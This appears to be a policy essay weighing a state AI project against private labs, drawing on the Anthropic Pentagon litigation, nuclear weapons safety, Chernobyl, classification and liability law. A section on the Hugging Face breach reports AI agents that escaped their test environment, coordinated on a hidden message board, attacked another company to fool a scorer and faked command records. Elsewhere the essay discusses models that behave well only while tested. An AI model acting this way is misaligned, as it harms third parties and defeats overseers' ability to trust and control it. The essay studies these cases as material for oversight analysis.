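Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. One designation was made under Section 3252, a law covering the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on that designation on 27 August, finding for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Once the military has a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot see how the military uses it, change it or shut it down, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before it goes into use. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but objected to the government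 punishing Anthropic as well.

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt how it works. Challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against court interference in military purchasing during an active conflict.

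On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld this designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted this training as manipulation and held that the law is about what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive. Katsas granted that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions", as quoted by RedState.

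The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulation. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military hands, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory supply updates.

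Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage, not for use against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

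On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that ruled for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has a permanent injunction in California but remains shut out of defence work under the 2018 law (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

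If the September ruling stands, it will affect other labs besides Anthropic. Much of making a model safe is training it to refuse requests, such as those for help building a biological weapon. The majority's reasoning would let a defence secretary treat that training as a security risk whenever it interfered with something the military wanted. The secretary would still have to find in writing that excluding a lab was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available. But a lab that hopes for defence contracts now has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models.

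### Refusing from inside the government

Anthropic says its refusal cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But it was able to refuse, publish its reasons and sue the government, and it won one of its two cases. The director of a state project would be in a much weaker position. She would have no contract to turn down, and normally no right to sue the government she worked for. If she thought a model too unreliable to choose targets, she could argue with her superiors or resign, but if she resigned, her replacement could approve the use.

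The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the strongest evidence that military demands are harder to resist than commercial ones. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because it concerned weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use a finished model more freely; it was not asking Anthropic to do less alignment research or to train something its staff thought uncontrollable. Officials could overrule their experts about targeting and still listen when the same experts warned that a model might escape. But they would have a motive to ignore that warning too, because holding back a model for safety would also deprive the military of a weapon.

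Anthropic's refusal also did little to restrain the military. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to his staff as "safety theater". Google's Gemini had been available on GenAI.mil since December, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) mentions plans to put Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, on the department's classified and unclassified networks. When there are several suppliers, a refusal by one mostly changes who does the work. A refusal by a sole supplier would matter far more, but a sole supplier created by consolidation couldn't refuse.

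The dispute also shows how much pressure the government can put on a company it doesn't own. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum that requires national security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum also places responsibility for the military's use of AI within the chain of command. Military aims therefore already influence what private labs offer, and advocates should compare a militarized state project with private labs that are already under pressure from the Pentagon.

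Even so, private labs keep some bargaining power, because agencies are slow to give up a supplier whose product they badly want. In April, while the Pentagon was still defending the designation in court, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

### The explosive in the W88

The Anthropic dispute shows who would win an argument about military uses, but it reveals little about how a military programme handles the risk of accidents. Nuclear weapons are a clearer example. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to review the safety of American warheads. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel, joined by John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate. They reported that December.

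A nuclear warhead contains ordinary chemical explosive, which compresses a plutonium core to start the nuclear reaction. If a fire or crash sets off this explosive, it can scatter plutonium over a wide area even without a nuclear explosion. The weapons laboratories had developed insensitive high explosive, which fire or impact is very unlikely to detonate. But the panel noted that, pound for pound, it has only about two-thirds the energy of the conventional kind. A warhead therefore needs more of it, which makes the warhead larger and heavier.

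The W88 warhead on the Navy's Trident II missile uses the conventional explosive. With the safer one, each missile would have had to carry fewer warheads or lose some range. The missile's layout adds to the danger because the warheads sit in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, and the Navy chose a high-energy propellant for that motor that can itself detonate. The panel worried that an accident while crews were handling a loaded missile could set off the propellant and then the explosive in the warheads. That could scatter plutonium, and the panel could not rule out some nuclear yield. It wanted the government to re-examine the missile's safety, and argued that the end of the Cold War allowed the country to give safety more weight relative to performance.

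No accident of this kind is publicly known, and the W88 has modern electrical safeguards against accidental arming. But the government never switched to the safer explosive. When it began producing refurbished W88s in 2021, it replaced the ageing conventional explosive with new explosive of the same type.

The Navy weighed a small chance of a terrible accident against a certain loss of performance, and chose performance. The Air Force chose differently for the W87, a warhead from the same decade, which uses insensitive explosive. Weight and space are tighter on a submarine missile, so the safer material would have reduced its performance more. Military aims don't always push safety aside, but they can when safety requires giving up something the service badly wants. Commercial aims can do the same, as the short testing periods at OpenAI suggest.

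The comparison with AI is imperfect, because weapons designers knew roughly how much range or payload they would lose by using the safer explosive and what kind of accident it would prevent. People who run a frontier AI project don't know how likely their models are to escape control, or how much a given delay would help. This uncertainty makes it easier for them to choose performance over safety and assume the danger is small.

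### Do armed forces want the same thing as alignment researchers?

Supporters of a state project have a good counterargument, which is that the military has its own reasons to pay for reliability. It needs weapons that follow orders, and a drone that attacks its own side is worse than no drone. The military also has a long record of investing in reliability. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons has for years required realistic testing and human judgement over the use of force, although Trump's June memorandum orders the Pentagon to update it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on explaining how AI systems reach their decisions and on protecting them from deception. The Navy has also run nuclear reactors for decades with a very good safety record.

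Much of the safety work a military would want would also help prevent loss of control. Commanders and alignment researchers both want a system that follows its instructions in unfamiliar conditions, resists hijacking by an enemy and shuts down on command. A commander would have considered the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face a serious failure because nobody ordered it, whatever the commander thought about the long-term dangers of AI.

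The two groups disagree more about what a system should do when it is unsure. American nuclear weapons designers aim for a weapon that always works when the president orders it to and never works otherwise. These goals conflict because every extra lock that prevents an accidental launch could also block an intended one. An AI system that stops and asks for help when its orders seem dangerous is safer in one respect, but in a battle the pause might get people killed. Katsas was worried about systems that don't work when ordered to. Reuters reported that he wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", and MeriTalk quotes his concern that a defence system might "fail to engage". People who fear loss of control worry mostly about systems that act without orders.

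Military aims and AI safety also allow for different rates of failure. An army at war might gladly use a drone that malfunctions on one mission in a thousand. If an AI system had the same chance of escaping control on each long task, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one escape in a thousand tasks would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An army can replace a lost drone, but it may not be able to recover an AI system that has copied itself elsewhere. Ordinary military standards of reliability would be far too loose for such a system, although the standards for nuclear weapons might not be.

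A system could also pass every test and still be dangerous, which is a harder problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how evaluators check Claude for military use: they give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and people. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it would be much less useful against a system that recognized the test and behaved well until it was over. Alignment researchers think this is one of the main ways control could be lost. To detect such behavior, evaluators would probably need to understand what happens inside the model as well as its answers.

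Security officials may be better prepared for this idea than most people, since their work includes looking for double agents. Michael's memorandum on Anthropic warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" in a "black box". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao also called it a black box. But both remarks apply to every frontier model, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which it distrusted, and bought similar technology from Anthropic's rivals. If officials had feared the models themselves, they would have paused all of them, or at least demanded the same proof of safety from each supplier.

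A perfectly obedient system would also be a problem, because it would carry out illegal orders that a human soldier might refuse. It would satisfy a commander and would not be out of control in the usual sense, but anyone worried about power concentration would consider it dangerous.

A state project would probably spend generously on security, robustness and ways to shut a system down. It might spend less on finding hidden dangers in models that already pass their tests, though private customers rarely pay for that research either. A director who took the problem seriously could do better than the private labs, because she would control a large budget and wouldn't need to earn a profit. But she would find it much harder to delay a model the armed forces were waiting for, because the officers asking for it could describe exactly what they would lose each month, while she could offer only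 an uncertain estimate of a harm that had not yet happened.

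## Would classification stop outsiders from catching mistakes?

A director who wanted to delay a model would need evidence that it was dangerous, and some of the best evidence about today's models comes from people outside the labs. Academics test released models, and independent safety groups publish the faults they find. If a state project classified its work, most of these outsiders would lose access to it. How much that would matter depends on what they catch that insiders miss, and on whether reviewers with security clearances could catch the same things.

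### How classification would reach AI research

Most American classification rests on an executive order, which any president can rewrite. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret depending on how much damage its release could do. To see it, a person must pass a background check to get a clearance at the right level, and show that their work requires that particular information. The most sensitive programmes are divided into compartments, each with its own list of approved people, so two colleagues with the same clearance may not be allowed to discuss their work.

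Compartments, which limit what a spy can steal, would also limit what a safety researcher could learn. Suppose one team in a state project discovered that a training method led models to hide their mistakes. A team using the same method in another compartment might never hear about it, unless an official who knew about both teams' work realized the finding mattered to the second.

The order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. Research that a lab funds itself is normally outside the order, but the same research done under a government contract could be classified. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. It also forbids them to classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. These limits would probably be weak in a state project, because officials could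 connect almost any finding about a frontier model to national security, and outsiders can't easily challenge the secrecy of a finding they have never heard of.

Nuclear secrecy is stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, information about how to design nuclear weapons or produce their fuel is secret from the moment it is created, even if no official has classified it. The government has claimed that this rule covers even private citizens working from public sources. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb by a journalist who had never had a clearance. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether such a broad rule is constitutional.

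Congress has not written a rule like this for AI. If it did, a graduate student who thought of a better way to train models might be breaking the law by telling a friend about it. But several existing powers could already reach some AI research:

- The Atomic Energy Act could apply to a model that knows too much about nuclear weapons, because its answers might contain nuclear secrets. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, began testing Anthropic's Claude for such knowledge in a classified setting.
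- The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, even if the government had no part in the invention. Labs can avoid this by not applying for patents.
- Export controls can restrict the sharing of unpublished technology with foreign citizens, including colleagues in the same American office. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.
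- The Defense Production Act might let the president force labs to accept defence contracts, which would make their work easier to classify. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, adds that the government might also use the Act to take control of the computing power that frontier training requires. She notes that experts dispute whether this would be feasible without approval from Congress or the courts.

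None of these powers would let the government classify the whole field immediately. A state project would make most of them unnecessary, because its researchers would work for the government from the start.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks this kind of secrecy could be disastrous. In the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that labs usually announce a new frontier capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects the delay to grow once AI can do much of a lab's research, because leaders will worry that publicity would alarm voters, spur on competitors or get the project shut down. He also expects secrets to be easier to keep, because fewer human researchers will need to know them.

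Kokotajlo predicts that only a few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the newest systems were aligned. An equally small group of company leaders and a few people from the executive branch would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. He expects the company to tell the White House early, since a president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might close it. A president who already knew would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. But the president would lack the expertise to judge a safety case and would hesitate to consult many outside experts because any of them might leak.

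Small groups make mistakes in every field, and usually someone notices and fixes them. Kokotajlo worries most about a fault that makes an AI system hide that fault. If the system is more capable than the people checking it, and they have trusted it with important work, one such fault could be catastrophic. He expects a hurried project to produce at least a few. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is aligned. They would have a strong motive to believe this, because otherwise they would have to admit that they had been taking enormous risks.

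The more people check a system, the more likely they are to find its flaws. If each reviewer independently has a 1 percent chance of spotting a certain flaw, 30 reviewers have a 26 percent chance of finding it between them, and 300 have a 95 percent chance. Real reviewers are less independent than this, especially if they work in the same building and report to the same boss. Adding more insiders is therefore less useful than adding people who were trained elsewhere and have no stake in the project. But outsiders who can't examine the system will probably find nothing, however many there are.

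Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because announcing progress towards AGI would start a fierce race, which someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AI to seize power. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what American labs are doing even if the American public doesn't. His example is the Manhattan Project, whose leaders kept it secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He also says he once took the concentration of power too lightly because he assumed it would be enough for good people to reach AGI first.

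Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, and outside scientists to study them and criticize the safety cases, while the weights stay protected from terrorists. Once a lab's systems passed certain benchmarks, it would have to keep a public record of its best internal results. It would also have to let at least 10,000 outside researchers use its internal models under heavy monitoring, and let employees criticize its safety case publicly without permission. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems, though he is less sure of these policies than of the problem.

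The weakest part of his case is the claim that openness would do little harm because China will know anyway. American companies are much worse at spying on one another than the Soviet Union was at spying on the Manhattan Project, so if a lab published its internal results, its competitors might learn which research was worth copying, and investors might give them the money to copy it. A state project would have no American competitors, so it would have one less reason for secrecy than a private lab. It probably still wouldn't be more open, because the officials in charge would be thinking about China.

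Kokotajlo aims his argument at companies as much as governments. The secret project he describes is a private lab working with the White House, and several of his proposals are promises he wants chief executives to make. If his essay counts against consolidation, it also counts against a private lab that hides its best models. Classification would make the secrecy harder to undo, though. A chief executive who changed her mind could publish a safety case the same day, while the director of a classified project would need permission to declassify it.

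### What Soviet engineers knew about Chernobyl

The Chernobyl disaster shows how a dangerous flaw can survive when the people who know about it don't have to answer to outsiders. On 26 April 1986, operators at the plant's fourth reactor triggered an emergency shutdown during a test. Power rose sharply and destroyed the reactor.

A reactor's control rods absorb neutrons, which slows the nuclear reaction. At Chernobyl, most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When operators raised a rod all the way, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so when the rod started to come down and the graphite displaced this water, the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. The rods also took 18 seconds to go in fully. If operators had raised nearly all of them, as they had on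 the night of the accident, trying to shut down the reactor could increase its power first.

According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), Soviet engineers had discovered this in late 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth reactor at Chernobyl. They proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many of them operators could raise completely. The chief design engineer told the other plants with this type of reactor about the problem and said he would correct it, but he never did. Many people seem to have thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

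Officials did hide an earlier warning. In 1975 an accident at the first reactor of this type, near Leningrad, released radioactive material. The government commission that investigated understood that the reactor's design was responsible, but the official explanation was a badly made fuel channel. The people running the other plants were not told the real cause, and the staff at Chernobyl didn't know it.

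Soviet experts were not frank with foreigners after the disaster either. At an international meeting in Vienna in August 1986, they blamed the operators and left out the flaw in the shutdown system. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Valery Legasov, a leading Soviet nuclear scientist, said the designer's only guilt was failing to foresee the operators' "awkward and silly acts". The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, found the Soviet account plausible. But when Western analysts tried to reproduce the accident, some of them couldn't get the power to rise as it had. They looked for a missing cause and were apparently the first to suggest in public that the shutdown itself had made the accident worse. Soviet experts admitted the effect in 1987. Outsiders with incomplete data had worked out in about a year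 what Soviet engineers had known for more than two years before the accident.

INSAG revised its view in a 1992 report, INSAG-7. It put more of the blame on the reactor's design and on a weak safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, though it still criticized the operators. INSAG could not be certain that the shutdown had caused the final surge, but called it "reprehensible" that people had known about the flaw for so long without fixing it. It also concluded that an independent technical review would surely have exposed the design's weaknesses.

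That is probably true, but engineers had already exposed the worst weakness in 1983 and told the other plants about it. INSAG-7 attributes the failure to fix it to ignored warnings and poor communication, and formal secrecy plays a small part in its account. The engineers had nobody with the power to make the designers act. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was part of the same ministry that had approved the reactor's design. Publicity might have helped by making the flaw harder to ignore. Less than six weeks after the disaster, the authorities announced their main safety measures, including keeping the rods partly inserted.

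An American state project would probably do better than the Soviet one did. The Soviet Union had no free press, independent courts or elected opposition to question the ministry, while classified programmes in the United States answer at least to congressional committees and inspectors general. Chernobyl is therefore poor evidence of how often an American project would hide its mistakes. It is better evidence that insiders can find a serious flaw, describe it correctly and still leave it in place, which can also happen in a private company.

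### How outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI also had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the behaviour that led to the attack had appeared in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI later admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

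The public found out because the agents attacked another company. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If the agents had never left OpenAI's own network, outsiders might still not know about them.

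OpenAI then asked the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and invited three outside AI safety researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three researchers took no payment. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they are unusually frank about what OpenAI did and didn't let them see.

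They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a store of software files that the agents had turned into a message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't search the company's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. The agreement limited them to seven questions and left out how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were any good.

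OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. In return, the investigators could tell readers whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that it hadn't, except where they noted otherwise.

The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI must break into a program by using a particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to do this way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though a handful had briefly considered it.

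The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the models were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They already had a way to generate the secret codes that proved success, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the agents' reason for breaking in.

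More access led to more discoveries. For their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received many more, covering most of the agents that had used the message board. They then searched for tampering and found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the record of a command they ran. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

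The three outside reviewers had far too much material to read themselves, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own view of events, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Outside scrutiny of AI may increasingly depend, as theirs did, on AI systems that nobody fully trusts.

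The biggest gap in the investigation was what caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether the developer's fixes would remove it. That could take weeks or months. The question of cause was off limits in this investigation, and to protect its intellectual property, OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Commercial secrecy had therefore already stopped outsiders from pursuing one of the most useful questions they could ask.

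### What secrecy protects

Secrecy has benefits. Some findings, if published, would help a rival catch up, and others would help criminals misuse a model. A detailed account of how a lab monitors its systems could show someone how to evade the monitoring. As with the theft of weights, secrecy would probably help more against weaker states and terrorists than against China.

Kokotajlo's compromise avoids much of this danger by keeping the weights protected, but safety and security are harder to separate than he suggests. A convincing safety case has to explain what could go wrong and why the safeguards would stop it. More detail makes the case easier to check but also more useful to an attacker. Even a fairly open system would have to restrict some details to a smaller group of trusted reviewers.

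Defenders of a state project can also point out that the private labs are not very open. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company never intended to release the main model in the July attack, so no outsider could have tested it beforehand. Many lab employees reportedly already think their labs' best models are too dangerous to release. If the labs come to agree, outsiders will have less access to the most advanced models, whether the state or private companies control them.

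Private labs still differ from a classified project because they have to sell something. Thousands of people test the models these labs release, and a fault in a released model is often present in related unreleased ones. Researchers also move between labs and publish some of their work. A classified project might release nothing, and its staff could go to prison for describing what they had seen. Consolidation would therefore make it much harder for outsiders to catch mistakes if it happened while labs were still releasing models close to their best. The loss would be much smaller if labs had already stopped doing so.

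### Could cleared reviewers replace open research?

The Hugging Face investigation resembled a classified review. Three trusted people visited a guarded site, studied material that nobody else could see and let their host remove secrets from the report. They learned a great deal in six days. A state project could give people like them clearances and let them stay much longer. It would have no trade secrets to protect from American competitors, so it might even let them study how it trained its models.

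Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a state project should exist, but she describes what stronger scrutiny inside one might look like. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or reject the training of new models. Development would stop at fixed checkpoints until staff had made an affirmative safety case, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Researchers who disagreed with a decision could formally object through a representative and stay anonymous. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.

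The board could force the project's managers to act, which would deal with the problem the engineers faced in 1983. No outside researcher has that power over a private lab today. A state project with such a board might get better scrutiny than private labs that nobody could stop. But Congress would have to create the board, and the president would have to tolerate it.

Cleared experts have done good work on nuclear weapons, as the Drell panel did on the W88. A case from cryptography shows that they can do good work and still miss things. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let officials with legal authority listen in. The encryption method was classified, so the government invited five outside cryptographers to examine it in secret. They found no significant risk that anyone would break it in the coming decades. The government published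 the method in 1998, and no one has publicly broken the full version since.

But in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, experimented with a prototype device that used the same system. He found that users could keep the encryption while preventing officials from listening in, which defeated the purpose of the chip. Blaze didn't need to see the classified method, because the weakness was in another part of the system. The five reviewers had given a good answer to a different question in their report.

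Cleared review of AI would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses. It should work well for definite questions, such as whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, whether its weights are secure, or what happened in a particular accident. For nuclear weapons it is better than open research, since reviewers need to know the secrets they are checking for. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration announced a filter they had developed together to detect dangerous nuclear conversations, and Anthropic offered to share its approach with other companies.

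Giving outside researchers clearances would be a much poorer substitute for open research on alignment, because nobody yet knows all the questions to ask. Progress depends on many people trying different ideas and checking one another's results. Clearances can take months, and most foreign researchers can't get one. Even a generous programme might admit only a few hundred people, while Kokotajlo wants 10,000. Those researchers would also depend on the project for their access, which could make them slower to criticize it.

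Cleared reviewers might not be free to warn the public, either. Wijk and colleagues were free to tell readers whether OpenAI had cut anything important. A cleared reviewer who believed officials had hidden a serious danger could report it to the board or Congress, but might break the law by telling anyone else.

A state project wouldn't have to classify everything. Congress could require it to publish its accidents and summaries of its safety cases, and to give uncleared researchers monitored access to all but its most sensitive models. This would preserve much of what outsiders now contribute, and might give them more information and access than the private labs do. It would be hard to get officials to comply, because they can lose their careers for releasing a damaging secret but rarely face consequences for classifying too much.

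## Would courts, whistleblowers and the press lose their hold?

People can also hold a lab accountable for its mistakes. Someone injured by an AI system can sue, an employee can report what she saw, and a journalist can publish it. Each of these would work differently if the developer were the federal government. To see how lawsuits would change, we can compare how courts would treat the same accident under a private developer and under the government.

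Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and takes over a hospital's computers to get more processing power. The software that controls drug doses fails, and one patient gets ten times the right amount and suffers permanent brain damage.

### Suing a private lab

If a private lab built the agent, the patient can sue it under tort law, the state law that decides when people must pay for injuries they cause. Her lawyers would probably allege negligence and would have to prove that the lab took too little care and that this caused her injury. The lab could plausibly reply that nobody could have foreseen this kind of attack, or that the hospital should have protected its computers better. Her lawyers might also argue for strict liability, under which people who do unusually dangerous things, such as blasting rock, pay for the damage however careful they were.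 Courts have not settled whether training a frontier model is that kind of activity.

Before the trial, in a stage called discovery, each side must give the other its relevant documents. The lab would have to hand over emails, test results and logs, and its engineers would have to answer questions under oath. A judge can keep trade secrets from the public but usually lets the other side's lawyers see them. The patient's lawyers could also ask how training had produced the agent's behaviour, and a judge could order the lab to answer. That question was off limits in the Hugging Face investigation.

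Many lawsuits end in a private settlement, so the public may learn much less than the lawyers do. But a lab that has ignored clear warnings has good reason to fear a trial, because a jury could award punitive damages on top of compensation for the plaintiff.

### Suing the government over the same accident

Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, a rule known as sovereign immunity. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the government liable for its employees' negligence much as a private employer would be. The patient could not sue the project's engineers instead, because a 1988 law puts the government in their place as the defendant. Several rules would change in the government's favour:

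| | Private lab | State project |
|---|---|---|
| Before suing | No special steps in most cases | A claim to the agency, which has six months to respond |
| Who decides the facts | Usually a jury | A judge |
| Strict liability | Possible | Never |
| Punitive damages | Possible in most states | Never |
| Who pays | The company and its insurers | Usually the Treasury |

The biggest obstacle is the Act's discretionary function exception, which keeps the government immune when officials make policy judgements. Courts use a test from *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), which the Tenth Circuit (1997) describes in two steps. The judge first asks whether the official had a choice. If a law, regulation or standing order specified exactly what to do, the official had none, and the exception doesn't apply. If the official did have a choice, the judge asks whether it was the kind that involves public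 policy, such as weighing safety against cost or national security. If it was, the suit fails even if the decision was careless.

Suppose the agent reached the hospital because the project's managers had connected the test to the internet, judging that this would save two months. The patient would almost certainly lose, because the managers had a choice and weighed safety against speed. If an engineer had instead skipped a check that the project's rules required before every test, the patient's claim could go ahead.

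Whether people can sue therefore depends heavily on how safety rules are worded. A law that told the project to "protect public safety" would let officials decide how, leaving an injured person almost nothing to sue over. A law that required a particular test before each training run would give that person stronger grounds if the project skipped the test. In *Berkovitz*, a baby had caught polio from a vaccine, and the Supreme Court let his family's suit continue because they alleged that regulators had licensed the vaccine without receiving safety data that their own rules required. Congress could make a state project easier to sue by writing specific duties into law. If it left the rules to the project, officials would have a reason to keep them vague.

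A recent Supreme Court decision helps the patient a little. In *Martin v. United States* (June 2025), a family sued after FBI agents raided their house by mistake. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States*, the justices unanimously held that the government can't escape liability just because its agents were furthering federal policy and obeying federal law. But the patient's main obstacle, the discretionary function exception, remains. SCOTUSblog's *Martin v. United States* explains that the special provision letting people sue over law enforcement wrongs such as assault and false arrest does not override that exception.

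If the patient were a soldier in a military hospital, she would probably have no claim against the government. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred service members from suing over injuries connected with their service, and in February 2025 it declined to reconsider that rule. A state project with military aims would probably deploy its systems in the armed forces early, so many of the first people they hurt might be unable to sue.

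### The Nevada fallout cases

The best guide to how courts would treat a dangerous state project is *Allen v. United States*, a suit brought by people who lived near the Nevada nuclear test site. The government exploded more than a hundred atomic bombs in the open air there between 1951 and 1962. Nearly 1,200 plaintiffs alleged some 500 deaths and injuries from fallout. They sued in 1979, after learning of their exposure, according to Monson (1985).

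Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims to find a common approach to the rest. In 1984 he ruled for the plaintiffs on nine and for the government on fourteen, and left one open. He found that officials had monitored the fallout badly and told local people too little about it. They had decided against testing milk, for example, "in order to avoid arousing public concern".

In *Allen v. United States* (1987), the Tenth Circuit threw out all nine awards. It did not decide whether the officials had been negligent, because it considered that irrelevant. Congress had told the Atomic Energy Commission to protect people's health but had let it choose the methods, and the plaintiffs could not point to a specific measure that the staff had failed to carry out. The court wrote that their whole case was that the government "could have made better plans", which was "probably correct" but not enough.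 Judge Monroe McKay agreed that Supreme Court precedent required this result, but complained that the old rule that "the king can do no wrong" still applied to all but the most trivial matters.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 1990 Congress apologized and passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain areas downwind of the tests and later developed specific cancers. Claimants did not have to prove negligence or show that fallout had caused their illness, which many could not have done in court. The programme stopped taking claims in 2024. In July 2025 Congress revived it, raised the payment to $100,000 and widened the area it covers.

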